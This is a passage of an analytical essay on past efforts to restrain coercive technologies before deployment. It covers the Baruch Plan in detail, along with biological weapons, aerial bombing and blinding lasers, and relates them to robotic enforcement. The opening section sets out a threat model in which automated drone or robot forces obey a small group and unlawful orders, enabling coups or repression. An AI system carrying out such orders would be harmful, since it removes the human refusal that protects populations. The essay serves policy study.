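# Past attempts to restrain powerful technologies before their deployment, and what they imply for robotic enforcement

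## What counts as a window between foresight and deployment

Robotic enforcement is policing or repression by machines, with so few people involved that their refusal could not stop it. No government yet controls a population this way. Every ruler so far, including the most brutal, has needed large numbers of soldiers and police, who have sometimes refused to shoot. *Mass Protests and the Military* (Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer, 2018) covers forty occasions between 1946 and 2014 when mostly peaceful crowds demanded a dictator's departure, the police failed to contain them and the outcome depended on the army. The army used large-scale violence in nineteen cases, staged a coup in six and held back in fifteen, either by staying in barracks, as in East Germany in 1989, or by openly siding with the crowd, as in Tunisia in 2011. Rulers lost office within a year in nineteen of the twenty-one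 cases where the army deserted them, compared with twelve of the nineteen where it obeyed. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011) also lists loyalty shifts, including among soldiers, as one way large nonviolent campaigns succeed. But refusal is unreliable protection. In Beijing in 1989, soldiers killed hundreds of people and no intact unit joined the protesters. The forty cases also exclude ordinary repression, which the police carried out without the army having to choose a side.

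Machines could remove even this unreliable check. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, warns in its 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups* that military robots that fully replaced soldiers could take their orders from one person or a small group. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, likewise argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained professionals would be more likely to object to. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites a recent example of such refusal from South Korea in 2024, when several commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. The number of people whose cooperation the ruler needs matters more than how clever the machine is. If ten hand-picked operators control a thousand drones, almost nobody is left who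 might refuse, whereas any pilot could if each drone had its own. Engineers could in principle build machines that reject unlawful orders, and Forethought favours work on AI systems trained to follow the law. But that safeguard lasts only as long as the people who control the software choose to keep it.

If the danger is visible before the machines are common, governments have some time to act. They have been in roughly this position before with other coercive technologies, meaning those that let their owner force others to comply by killing, injuring, confining or threatening them. People most often cite four attempts at restraint as cases of acting early, though they were early in quite different senses. The Baruch Plan of 1946 was an American proposal to place atomic energy under an international authority. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans both producing and possessing germ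 weapons. A declaration at the Hague peace conference of 1899 placed a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons, and a protocol of 1995 outlawed lasers designed to blind people permanently.

### Four dates and three kinds of window

A window is the time between credible foresight of a technology's coercive use and its wide deployment. Four dates fix its position.

Credible foresight begins when people with the relevant expertise give governments specific reasons to expect that the technology will work and will let its owner coerce others. The warning that Albert Einstein signed and sent to President Roosevelt in 1939 qualifies. Fiction, such as the 1914 novel in which H. G. Wells described atomic bombs, does not, because governments could not have acted on it. The first working example is the first device that does in a trial what the weapon is supposed to do. First use means use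 against an enemy or a population. Wide deployment means that the forces concerned routinely have the weapon and keep it ready. First use can come long before or long after wide deployment. The United States dropped two atomic bombs years before it had such weapons ready in quantity, while several states have kept weapons ready for decades without using them.

These dates mark out three situations, and a government that wants restraint faces a different task in each.

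Before a weapon is invented, nobody has one to give up, but it is hard to get anyone to care about restricting it. When Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue of blinding lasers in 1986, most governments thought such weapons were science fiction.

After a weapon's first use and before rivals acquire it, nobody doubts what it does, but one state has it and the others want it. Restraint then depends on whether that state will give up its lead and on what the others will accept in the meantime.

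Between stockpiling and large-scale use, several states may hold the weapon, and each has officers and laboratories with a stake in keeping it. When Human Rights Watch called for a ban on autonomous weapons, the group's Steve Goose warned that once countries have invested, "it will become harder to persuade them to give it up" (Human Rights Watch, 2012). Stockpiling can also help the case for restraint, because armies that have tested a weapon sometimes find they have little use for it.

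Neil Renic, a researcher on the regulation of armed conflict, instead classifies regulation by how much a weapon has been used. In a seminar at Oxford University, he distinguished regulation before a weapon is used in battle, while its use is new and limited, and after long and wide use. This suits the laws of war, where the evidence of suffering comes from use, but it would group a stockpiled weapon that has never been used with one that exists only on paper. Those two cases are very different if we want to know why an owner would give a weapon up.

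### The dates in four cases

| | Atomic weapons | Biological weapons | Bombing from the air | Blinding lasers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible foresight | 1939 | By 1925 | 1899 | 1986 |
| First working example | July 1945 | 1930s | About 1910 | By early 1995 |
| First use | August 1945 | 1940 (Japan, in China) | November 1911 (Italy, in Libya) | None in battle before the ban |
| Wide deployment | Early 1950s | 1950s, as stockpiles | 1914–18 | Has not happened |
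| Attempted restraint | June 1946 | April 1972 | July 1899 | October 1995 |
| Gap from foresight to restraint | 7 years | 47 years | Less than 1 year | 9 years |
| Restraint compared with first use | 10 months after | 32 years after | 12 years before | No earlier use |
| Length of window (foresight to wide deployment) | About 12 years | About 30 years | About 17 years | Still open |

Some of these entries are judgements, and different choices would change the gaps. German agents infected horses and mules with disease during the First World War, so one could put the first use of biological weapons at 1915. Governments also agreed not to use bacteriological weapons in war in 1925, long before they agreed not to own them. If the table used that earlier agreement instead, the gap for biological weapons would shrink from 47 years to zero. Austrian forces sent bombs over Venice by unmanned balloon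 in 1849, half a century before the Hague conference discussed aerial bombing. The table dates bombing from the aeroplane because that was when every major army took it up.

On any plausible dating, the Baruch Plan came after the weapon it was meant to control. Bernard Baruch presented it to the United Nations ten months after Hiroshima, when one state had the bomb and had used it, so the plan falls between first use and spread. The Biological Weapons Convention came at an even later stage, after Japan had used germ weapons and the United States had built a stockpile and renounced it. Both are useful evidence on how owners come to give up a weapon, or fail to, but poor evidence on whether governments can stop one that nobody has built.

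Even blinding lasers existed before they were banned. Manufacturers were advertising two models in early 1995, and Kumst notes in *The Case for Preventive Arms Control* (2017) that some armed forces already had such weapons, though none had deployed them on the battlefield. Only the 1899 declaration, among the restraints in the table, preceded a working example of the weapon that later mattered, the aeroplane. Its drafters were thinking of balloons, and it expired before the first bomb was dropped from an aeroplane. These four cases therefore include no successful restraint before invention and one clear success before wide deployment.

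Human Rights Watch warned in 2012 that autocrats could turn fully autonomous weapons on their own people. Two years later, with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, it published the first detailed assessment of such weapons in law enforcement (Human Rights Watch, 2014). If the 2012 warning counts as credible foresight, the window for robotic enforcement has been open for about fourteen years, already longer than the atomic one. It is less clear which kind of window this is. The components are past first use, since armies routinely use armed drones and crude autonomous ones have appeared in Ukraine, but no one has yet built a police force that can do without human officers.

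### Collingridge's dilemma

The standard objection to acting as early as possible comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, who argued in 1980 that technology is hard to control both early and late. While a technology is young and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify restricting it. By the time the harms are plain, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling quote the passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* and complain that people cite it far more often than they read the rest of the work it comes from.

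Poison gas was hard to restrain both before and after its deployment. At The Hague in 1899, the American delegate Alfred Thayer Mahan objected to a ban on gas shells because nobody had yet developed them, so nobody could show that they were inhumane or needlessly cruel. By 1915 the use of gas in Belgium had provided that proof, but neither side was going to stop on its own.

In the second half of the dilemma, a technology becomes hard to redirect for reasons beyond sunk money. Organisations grow up around it and defend it, and customers and suppliers plan on it staying. Collingridge also counted competition, including between nation-states, as a reason, because rivals put their effort into doing the same thing better and stop looking for alternatives, which describes an arms race fairly well.

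*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, reviews four decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds that Collingridge's dilemma is real but often milder than his statement of it suggests. A new technology may do harm in a familiar way. For example, regulators can limit a new engine's emissions of known pollutants without understanding the engine. Other risks, such as those of civil aviation, stay under control despite poor knowledge because a few competent organisations run the equipment and build in wide safety margins. Control has worked least well where the harm arises in a way nobody had identified, where it depends mainly on how people choose to use the technology, or where the technology is too loosely defined for a rule to target it accurately. Artificial intelligence is one of the article's examples of loose definition.

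Robotic enforcement falls on both sides of that division. People already know what it is like when a government shoots demonstrators or locks up its critics, and these acts are no harder to recognise when a machine replaces the policeman. The early ignorance that Collingridge stressed is therefore a weaker excuse for waiting here than it would be with a new chemical. But the harm depends almost wholly on who gives the orders, and the same patrol robot might guard a warehouse or clear a square. The environmental record is also no guide to how a government might restrain itself, because limits on pollution mostly restrain other people. No outside regulator stands ready to make a government comply with limits on its own means of coercion.

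### Revising the rule later

The usual reply to Collingridge is that the first rule doesn't have to be right. Collingridge himself advised decision-makers to prefer choices that are easy to reverse, keep several options open, and go on looking for mistakes after they decide. Law can work the same way. Later drafters can extend an early rule that turns out too narrow, and governments that have accepted that a weapon needs limits find it awkward to return to having none. Chemical weapons are the best example. The 1899 conference adopted a declaration against gas shells over Mahan's objection, and a 1925 treaty banned the use of gas in war. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also banned production and possession and, as the Hoover Institution notes, gave an international organisation intrusive powers to check compliance.

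This is a good answer to the claim that early rules are pointless, but it is less reassuring as a plan, because those steps took ninety-four years and the gas attacks of the First World War happened in between. Revision can also weaken a rule. The ban on bombing from balloons came up for renewal just as aircraft were becoming useful, and the countries that led in building them would not extend it.

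Amodei gives a current example of proceeding in steps, though it concerns AI regulation in general. He cites Collingridge's dilemma and recalls that in 2023 and 2024 the form of AI's risks was so unclear that detailed laws might have missed them. His company therefore first backed transparency rules, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. He now calls for mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models. He has an obvious interest in these rules because his own company must follow them. He also concedes that the early actions governments are now taking may be at least a year behind the technology. Such delay is the main weakness of any approach that waits for evidence.

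When a rule on weapons used between states turns out to be bad, the states it harms usually survive and can demand a better one. A population under effective robotic enforcement might not keep enough power to get a bad rule changed. If so, the case for accepting an imperfect rule early is stronger than the history of battlefield weapons would suggest.

### What would count as success

Claims that early restraint "worked" or "failed" tend to mix up three standards: whether governments adopted a rule, whether they obeyed it, and whether the harm it was meant to prevent happened.

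The four cases meet these standards to different degrees, so a single verdict would be misleading. Governments never adopted the Baruch Plan, yet no state has used an atomic weapon in war since 1945. They did adopt the Biological Weapons Convention, and although the Soviet Union, one of its sponsors, ran a large secret weapons programme in breach of it, large-scale germ warfare has not followed. The 1899 declaration was easy to obey because hardly anyone had the means to break it, and it did not protect cities in later wars. Only the blinding-laser protocol does well on all three standards. It had 110 states parties by July 2024, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, and no army has made blinding a regular method of war. It is hard to say how much the protocol contributed to this, because armies saw little military use in the weapon to begin with.

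The verdict on an early rule also depends on when it is judged. Someone in 1916 would have called the Hague declaration on gas worthless, but by 1993 it could be called a foundation for later rules. The longer view has some merit, but it needs a limit. If any broken rule counts as groundwork for a better one that may come generations later, then no early rule can ever fail, and the assessment ignores the people gassed in the meantime.

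For coercive technology, the third standard has to be read broadly, because a weapon can intimidate people without being fired. If everyone knew that a government had machines that could clear any street, the streets might stay quiet and there might be no casualties. That would look like harm avoided if we counted only deaths, but it could equally mean that people were too afraid to protest. A fair measure therefore has to include whether people can still gather and oppose their government without fear of the machines.

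## The attempt at international control of atomic energy, 1939–1946

Physicists foresaw the atomic bomb six years before anyone built one, and they made the first attempt to restrain it. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, split uranium atoms by bombarding them with neutrons, uncharged particles from the atomic nucleus. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany and was now in New York, saw that if each split released more than one neutron, a chain reaction could spread from atom to atom and perhaps power a bomb. He had thought of chain reactions in 1933 and had given his patent on them to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

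In February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose Paris laboratory was doing the same experiments, and suggested that physicists keep such results out of the journals. By March Szilard and Enrico Fermi, working separately at Columbia University, had each found the extra neutrons. They sent their papers to a journal but asked the editor to hold them. Joliot-Curie's team published anyway and turned down a second appeal in April, partly because newspapers had already reported on the subject. Szilard and Fermi then published too. Within days of the second French paper, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about the possibility of a nuclear explosive.

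Withholding research worked better once the war gave everyone a reason to do it. From 1940 American journals held back fission papers under a voluntary scheme, and Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that very pure graphite could help sustain a chain reaction. German physicists, who had tested impure graphite, wrongly ruled out graphite and relied on scarce heavy water. But in 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flerov, noticed that the leading American physicists had disappeared from the journals, and he warned Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

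### From secrecy to diplomacy

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, thought secrecy between allies would make an arms race more likely. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks on controlling it (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021). His July memorandum to Roosevelt called for a full exchange of information and some guarantee of common security, but proposed nothing specific on inspection, raw materials or what to do with existing plants. In September, Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to keep the project secret and to make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. Soviet spies had already reported on the project, so telling Stalin would have given away less than they supposed.

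Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of American wartime science, made a similar case to the secretary of war that month. They expected the American and British lead to last no more than three or four years, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb programme. They proposed sharing scientific information with all countries and letting an international organisation carry out inspections, while keeping manufacturing and military details secret.

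In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard and chaired by James Franck, wrote the Franck Report. They opposed a surprise attack on Japan and wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb first on a desert or a barren island, in front of observers from many countries. Their main argument was that a country that had secretly built such a weapon and used it without warning would struggle to persuade others that it wanted the weapon abolished. They also thought signatures on a treaty would not be enough, and suggested rationing uranium and tracking what each country did with its share. A panel of four senior scientists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, replied that they could suggest no demonstration likely to end the war.

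After Hiroshima, international control quickly became official policy. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for a United Nations commission on atomic energy. Bush wrote a plan in which countries would first open up their basic research, then accept UN inspection while gradually exchanging information about raw materials and plants. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. State Department officials loosened this staging so that one stage could begin before the previous one was complete. Secretary of State James Byrnes took the revised plan to Moscow in December, and Stalin agreed to a commission. The General Assembly created it on 24 January 1946.

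### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

Washington still had no detailed proposal to put before the commission. Byrnes gave the job to a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which appointed five consultants under David Lilienthal, the head of a federal electricity and flood-control agency. Oppenheimer was the only physicist, and the others came from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. After seven weeks they produced the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, published as Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*.

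The consultants first looked for a way to make inspection work, but unanimously concluded that inspection alone would fail. The steps from uranium ore to a reactor are largely the same as those from ore to a bomb. If countries promised only not to make bombs, inspectors in every country would have to judge the real purpose of lawful mines and plants at every step. They would also need to know as much as the people they were checking, because they could not search for a factory that used a principle unknown to them.

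The human problems worried Barnard and colleagues even more. A single plant for separating uranium by diffusion would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check individuals as well as instruments and keep track of where scientists and perhaps even students were working. The consultants thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. Able engineers would not want a career of auditing and suspicion. While countries competed to develop atomic energy, each would fear that the others were cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

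The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations take over the dangerous work from governments. Any country caught doing that work itself would be in breach, whatever its excuse. If anyone else opened a uranium mine, that alone would be a warning, or "red light". Inspectors would only have to find out whether the mine existed, which is much easier than proving what its owner intended.

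The approach suited atomic energy because all of it depended on one material. Uranium was the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction. Thorium, another heavy metal, could yield explosive material only if uranium was also used. The consultants believed that rich deposits of either were confined to special geological conditions, and neither had much commercial use. But by the 1950s uranium had turned out to be more abundant than people had thought, as Summerscales notes in *The Race to Nonproliferation* (2026), and controlling the mines was no longer workable.

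The authority would have had four main jobs:

- It would survey the world's uranium and thorium, own or lease all useful deposits, and run the mines and refineries.
- It would own and operate every plant that made bomb material in quantity, including the American ones at Oak Ridge and Hanford.
- It alone would do research on atomic explosives, so that no government could get ahead of it.
- It would license safer work by governments and companies, such as small research reactors and some power stations, and lease them the fuel.

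The consultants estimated that about half of any large atomic power industry would remain under the authority's control, because the safer reactors needed fuel that only the dangerous ones could make.

The authority would have had no army capable of defending its plants and stockpiles. Barnard and colleagues expected at most a token UN guard. They proposed instead to spread these facilities among countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would still have similar ones on theirs. If the authority suspected a hidden site, it might take its evidence to the International Court, which could ask the government to let inspectors in.

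### How denaturing was supposed to help

Leasing fuel to governments would undermine international control if they could put it straight into bombs. The consultants proposed "denaturing" the fuel by mixing the explosive material with another isotope, a variant of the same element with different nuclear properties. The mixture would still run a reactor but would make a poor explosive or none. Isotopes of an element behave alike chemically, so ordinary chemistry could not separate them. To make a bomb, a government would need a separation plant of the same general kind as Oak Ridge, though smaller. The consultants thought a government that diverted the fuel from one licensed power reactor might take two or three years to make a few weapons.

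Newspaper readers took this to mean that science had found a way to make atomic fuel harmless. Twelve scientists from the bomb project, including Oppenheimer, corrected them in a State Department press release of 9 April, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). They wrote that building a separation plant and processing enough fuel for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years, but that a government that had already built a plant in secret would need only months. In some cases, denatured material might still explode, though with much less force.

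Denaturing works reasonably well for uranium, so Zaidi and Dafoe are too harsh in dismissing it as technically impossible. Most power reactors today run on uranium too dilute to make a bomb without further enrichment. Denaturing does not work for plutonium, as the United States showed in 1962 when it exploded a device made from reactor-grade plutonium. Even for uranium, denaturing only delays the making of a bomb, which is useful only if somebody notices the diversion and acts in time.

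### Giving up the monopoly by stages

The consultants fixed only part of the timetable. They said control of raw materials had to come first, because everything else depended on it, and left the handover of American plants and bombs to negotiation.

Acheson's committee, which included Bush, Conant and General Leslie Groves, the army officer who had run the bomb project, outlined a release of secrets in four steps. Governments would first get enough information to judge the plan. Once the authority was set up, it would receive most of the remaining science, then industrial know-how when it was ready to run plants, and finally the design of the bomb. The committee thought the first step might shorten a capable rival's five-year effort by as much as a year. Barnard and colleagues promised that the United States would remain in a favourable position throughout, because it would still have plants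 on its own soil if the scheme collapsed halfway. Acheson's committee stressed that the plan did not require the country to stop making bombs at the outset.

### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised presidents since the First World War, to present the American proposal. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), his speech to the UN commission on 14 June, kept most of the consultants' structure, including the monopoly on explosives research and the spreading of plants around the world. His main changes concerned punishment, the veto and the timing of American disarmament.

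The consultants had set no penalties. They relied on early warning, after which other countries would do whatever they thought necessary. Baruch wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for five offences:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally
- possessing or separating bomb material illegally
- seizing a plant or other property that the authority owned or licensed
- wilfully interfering with the authority's work
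- setting up or running a dangerous project without a licence or in breach of one.

He wanted the penalties to be immediate and certain but did not say what they should be. He suggested that individuals might stand trial, as Nazi leaders were then doing at Nuremberg.

Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto action against itself or a friend. Baruch wanted to remove that protection from anyone who broke the atomic treaty, because a violator might be able to build a bomb quickly. He thought another country starting from scratch might need several years, but once the authority had built plants around the world, a government that seized one might need only twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret. The change may have mattered less than the argument over it suggests, because, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out, the only real sanction against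 a great power that broke the treaty would be the threat of war, with or without a veto.

The question of when the United States would give up its bombs had been open until Baruch set conditions. It would stop making them and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working and governments had agreed on the punishments. Zaidi and Dafoe add that he insisted on a survey of Soviet resources as a first step, which would have let the United States learn a good deal and then withdraw with little loss. But the order of events had already favoured the United States before Baruch made it stricter. The consultants had also put raw materials first, so the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory early under either plan.

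Baruch was also gentler on mine owners than the consultants, who wanted the authority to do all the mining. He spoke more vaguely of bringing uranium and thorium under the authority's "dominion", with the form of control depending on the deposit, and asked for as little interference as possible with existing private and state arrangements. And he told the delegates that the public had overestimated denaturing.

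### Gromyko's reply

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, reversed the order. His *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946) proposed that countries ban the use, production and storage of atomic weapons at once and destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Only the United States had any. Each government would have six months to pass its own laws punishing violators. The treaty would take effect once the Security Council had approved it and half the signatories, including all five permanent members of the council, had ratified it.

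The draft did not provide for inspection. Gromyko proposed two committees, one to organise the exchange of scientific information and the other to study how to prevent harmful uses. He insisted that the veto stay "in any circumstances", according to a contemporary N.Z. Press Association report, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. A week later, the American embassy in Moscow told Washington in a telegram that the proposal was "thoroughly disingenuous" and obscured the basic issue of inspection (State Department, 1946).

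| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report (March 1946) | Baruch's speech (14 June) | Gromyko's draft (19 June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | The authority owns or leases them and does the mining | The authority has "dominion"; details vary by deposit | Governments keep them |
| Plants making bomb material | The authority owns and runs them | The authority manages them and owns the product | Governments keep them |
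| Inspection | Mainly of raw materials, with lighter checks on licensed work | Similar, with guaranteed access | None; a committee studies the question |
| Punishment | Not specified | Penalties fixed in advance | National criminal law |
| Security Council veto | Left open | No protection for violators | Kept |
| American bombs | Given up at a stage to be negotiated | Given up after controls and penalties are in place | Destroyed within three months |

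### Six months of talks

The commission's twelve members were Canada and the eleven countries then on the Security Council. Its early meetings made the disagreement clear. After five informal sessions in July, the Australian chairman listed three questions for the delegates to settle, according to the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946): whether a ban should stand alone or form part of a wider system of control, what controls were necessary, and how they would fit with the rest of the United Nations. Gromyko answered the second question on 31 July, telling a committee that the Americans had greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. He added that the Security Council could impose sanctions on violators, as the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported, but the veto would still apply to those sanctions.

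The delegates then asked their scientists whether effective control was possible at all, and the scientists met almost daily through August to find an answer. On 26 September the scientists, who had deliberately left politics out, agreed unanimously that nothing in the available facts suggested that control was technically unfeasible. The Soviet member voted in favour but called most of the conclusions hypothetical, because the available information was limited and incomplete. From October the delegates met about twice a week to work out safeguards for each step from the mine to the reactor.

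That technical work did not settle the political dispute. In November the commission decided to report by the end of the year, before several members lost their seats. On 5 December Baruch submitted a text saying that a ban on atomic weapons could work only as part of a treaty creating a full system of control. Gromyko sent it to Moscow in a telegram now published by the Wilson Center (1946). By late December the Soviet delegate was refusing to discuss the draft report, and the other delegates were still arguing over a clause under which no country could escape punishment "by veto or otherwise".

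On 30 December the commission approved the report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Gromyko had asked again that morning for an early ban, according to a news report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The large majority was of little use, because any treaty needed Soviet agreement and the Soviet Union could block action in the Security Council.

The talks went on for another two and a half years. In March 1947 Gromyko complained that an international authority with unlimited control would mean unlimited interference in a country's internal affairs, as a newspaper reported under the headline *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*. In June he moved closer to a compromise, proposing an international body that would inspect atomic plants and mines periodically and whenever it suspected a breach. But governments would keep the plants, and the inspectors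 could only make recommendations. Barnard and colleagues had examined and rejected nearly the same system.

In 1948 the United States proposed suspending the work of the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Dmitry Manuilsky, the Ukrainian delegate, told the UN Security Council that this would wreck the General Assembly's resolutions on removing atomic weapons from national armaments. The Soviet Union vetoed the suspension, and the General Assembly asked the commission to carry on, but it made no progress and stopped work on 29 July 1949. A month later the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan. The General Assembly formally dissolved the commission in January 1952.

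The weapons became harder to account for during the talks. The French delegation's scientific adviser later argued, in a recollection published by the IAEA, the UN's atomic agency, that when the commission announced its deadlock, the American stock was still too small for the United States to have hidden a significant number of bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe put that stock at fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959. Ten hidden bombs would have been more than half of the arsenal in 1947 but less than 0.1 percent of it by 1959.

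### How long the monopoly was expected to last

American officials and scientists disagreed widely about how soon a rival would have the bomb. Some estimated the length of the American lead and others the date of the first Soviet weapon, so their estimates are only roughly comparable.

| Who | When | Estimate | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | A lead of no more than three or four years | 1947–48 |
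| Franck Report | June 1945 | Three or four years to overcome the head start | 1948–49 |
| Barnard and colleagues | March 1946 | A profound change within five to twenty years | 1951–66 |
| Groves | About 1946 | One to two more decades | 1956–66 |
| Central Intelligence Agency | July 1949 | Most likely mid-1953; mid-1950 at the earliest | 1953 |
| First Soviet test | | | August 1949 |

The scientists came closest to predicting when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. Bush and Conant's estimate was a year or so too early, and the Franck Report's was almost exactly right. The scientists reasoned from the physics, which was known everywhere, and assumed that a capable country would need about as long as the United States had. *The Quick and the Dead* (Williams 2005) gives Groves's longer estimate, which rested largely on the belief that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium. When Szilard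 visited Byrnes in May 1945 to warn of an arms race, Byrnes replied that, according to Groves, Russia had no uranium. But the Soviet Union found ore at home and took more from Czechoslovakia and East Germany.

Spying also helped the Soviet Union build its bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, passed on the design of the American plutonium bomb, which the Soviets copied for their first test. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved them a year or two. Without it, the test might have come in 1950 or 1951, still well before Groves expected it.

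The Soviet test surprised most American planners. An official who trusted Groves's estimate in June 1946 would have expected to have ten years or more to negotiate while only the United States had the bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one just over three years later.

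## Why the atomic plan failed: a lead to give up and inspection to accept

The negotiators were deadlocked by the end of 1946, even though their scientists had found no technical obstacle to international control of atomic energy. Different writers have blamed the order of the plan's steps, the dangers of inspection, the intentions of the two governments and the disorder of American policy. Which explanation is right matters because negotiators can rewrite a bad timetable, but redrafting doesn't help if one side never wanted a deal.

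### The two cards

The Baruch Plan required a survey of Soviet uranium before any American disarmament. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, objected to this sequence in a letter to the president on 23 July 1946. He wrote, in a passage quoted by Zaidi and Dafoe, that the Soviet Union had only "two cards": American ignorance of its scientific progress, and American ignorance of its uranium and thorium. The United States had a stockpile of bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and bases covering half the globe. It was asking the Soviet Union to reveal both secrets at once, and would then decide whether to proceed.

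Staging was hard to get right because nobody can take information back. If the scheme had collapsed after the survey, the United States would still have known where the Soviet mines were.

Wallace wanted a treaty that laid down "a definite sequence of events", so that each side would know in advance what it would get and when, he wrote in a letter printed as Wallace (1946), *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence*. He also asked how Americans would feel if Russia alone had the bomb, and had 10,000-mile bombers and air bases within a thousand miles of the American coast. Baruch told reporters that Wallace's account of the plan was "misinformation or complete distortion". Wallace replied that Baruch's inflexibility had created the impasse, according to the editors' notes to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*.

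Baruch had a partial defence for relying on stages. At a meeting recorded in the U.S. State Department's atomic energy files, he pointed out that the Acheson-Lilienthal Report had also relied on stages and that Senators Connally and Vandenberg had been emphatic about them. Any treaty needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, so he could hardly ignore the two senators.

A fairer timetable might not have produced a treaty. Gromyko's draft had the opposite fault, since the United States would have disarmed first and received no inspection in return. According to *The Manhattan Project*, the Soviet delegates argued that talks could not be fair while the Americans could use their monopoly to coerce everyone else. As a compromise, the United States could have stopped making bombs on the day the surveyors arrived and given up its stock in batches as they finished each region. But for most of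 that time it would still have had the only engineers who had ever built a bomb. Even Wallace conceded that the Soviet government might prefer to stall until it caught up, according to *Wallace Again*, a September 1946 newspaper report in Papers Past.

### Why inspection was dangerous

Stalin had reason to see a risk in foreign inspectors, because what they learned about the location of Soviet atomic plants could also help the United States bomb them. Zaidi and Dafoe report that American war planners in the late 1940s had immense difficulty choosing targets in the Soviet Union because they knew so little about it. A survey of Soviet mines and plants would have filled many of the gaps. Several American generals favoured attacking before the Soviet Union had a bomb, and in 1949 the military analyst George Eliot publicly proposed an ultimatum that the United States would bomb Soviet atomic plants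 unless the Soviet Union accepted the Baruch Plan.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) offer a general theory of this problem. Arming is expensive, and rivals could save the money by agreeing on the outcome that an arms race would produce anyway. Coe and Vaynman argue that they rarely do so because of a transparency-security trade-off, in which inspection thorough enough to reveal cheating may also expose the inspected state to attack. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat, but they point out that a government could remove that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they like. The trade-off explains why governments refuse.

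Their model has two states, A and B, and A is worried that B will arm. In each period they divide a disputed prize, and A either offers B a share or takes a costly action, such as going to war or building up its own forces. B decides whether to admit inspectors, whether to accept the offer and whether to invest in new weapons. Under an arms control deal, B does not arm, and A gives B a bigger share than it otherwise would.

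The model rests on several assumptions:

- Each state acts as a single decision-maker.
- Both know everything about each other's position except whether B is secretly investing in arms.
- Inspectors may miss cheating but never report it falsely.
- Running the inspections costs nothing.
- Conflict destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over.
- Opening up to inspectors never helps B in a conflict and may help A.

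A deal with inspection has to meet two conditions. First, B must not gain by cheating in secret:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here k is the cost of trying to arm for one period, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that has failed so far. W is what B could get from a conflict once it had the new weapon, V is what B gets if A catches and punishes it, and S is the value the two sides save by keeping the deal. The discount factor δ, which is less than 1, makes future gains count for less than present ones. The left-hand side is the most A can offer B for complying, multiplied by the chance that A detects cheating. The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat.

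The second condition covers open betrayal:

1 + δA(τ) − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V₀] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

A(τ) is what A could get from a conflict after inspecting B, and V₀ is what B gets without a deal. The right-hand side is the value of the whole prize over time. If B could do well by expelling the inspectors and arming, and A could do well by using what the inspectors had learned to attack, the prize may be too small to keep both in the deal.

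Better inspection raises τ, which makes secret cheating less attractive, but it may also raise A(τ), which makes an attack more attractive. A deal is possible only if some level of inspection meets both conditions. Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspectors learned nothing useful except whether B was cheating, some level of inspection would always work, even if B could arm quickly and A could respond only slowly. With perfect inspection, A would see B's cheating at once and be no worse off than without a deal.

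### An example with numbers

This example uses invented numbers and reduces the model to a single choice. Suppose the prize is worth 100 points. Without a deal, the two states race, B ends up with 60 and A with 20, and the race wastes the other 20. Both would therefore prefer a deal that gave B 70 and A 30, if each could trust the other to keep it.

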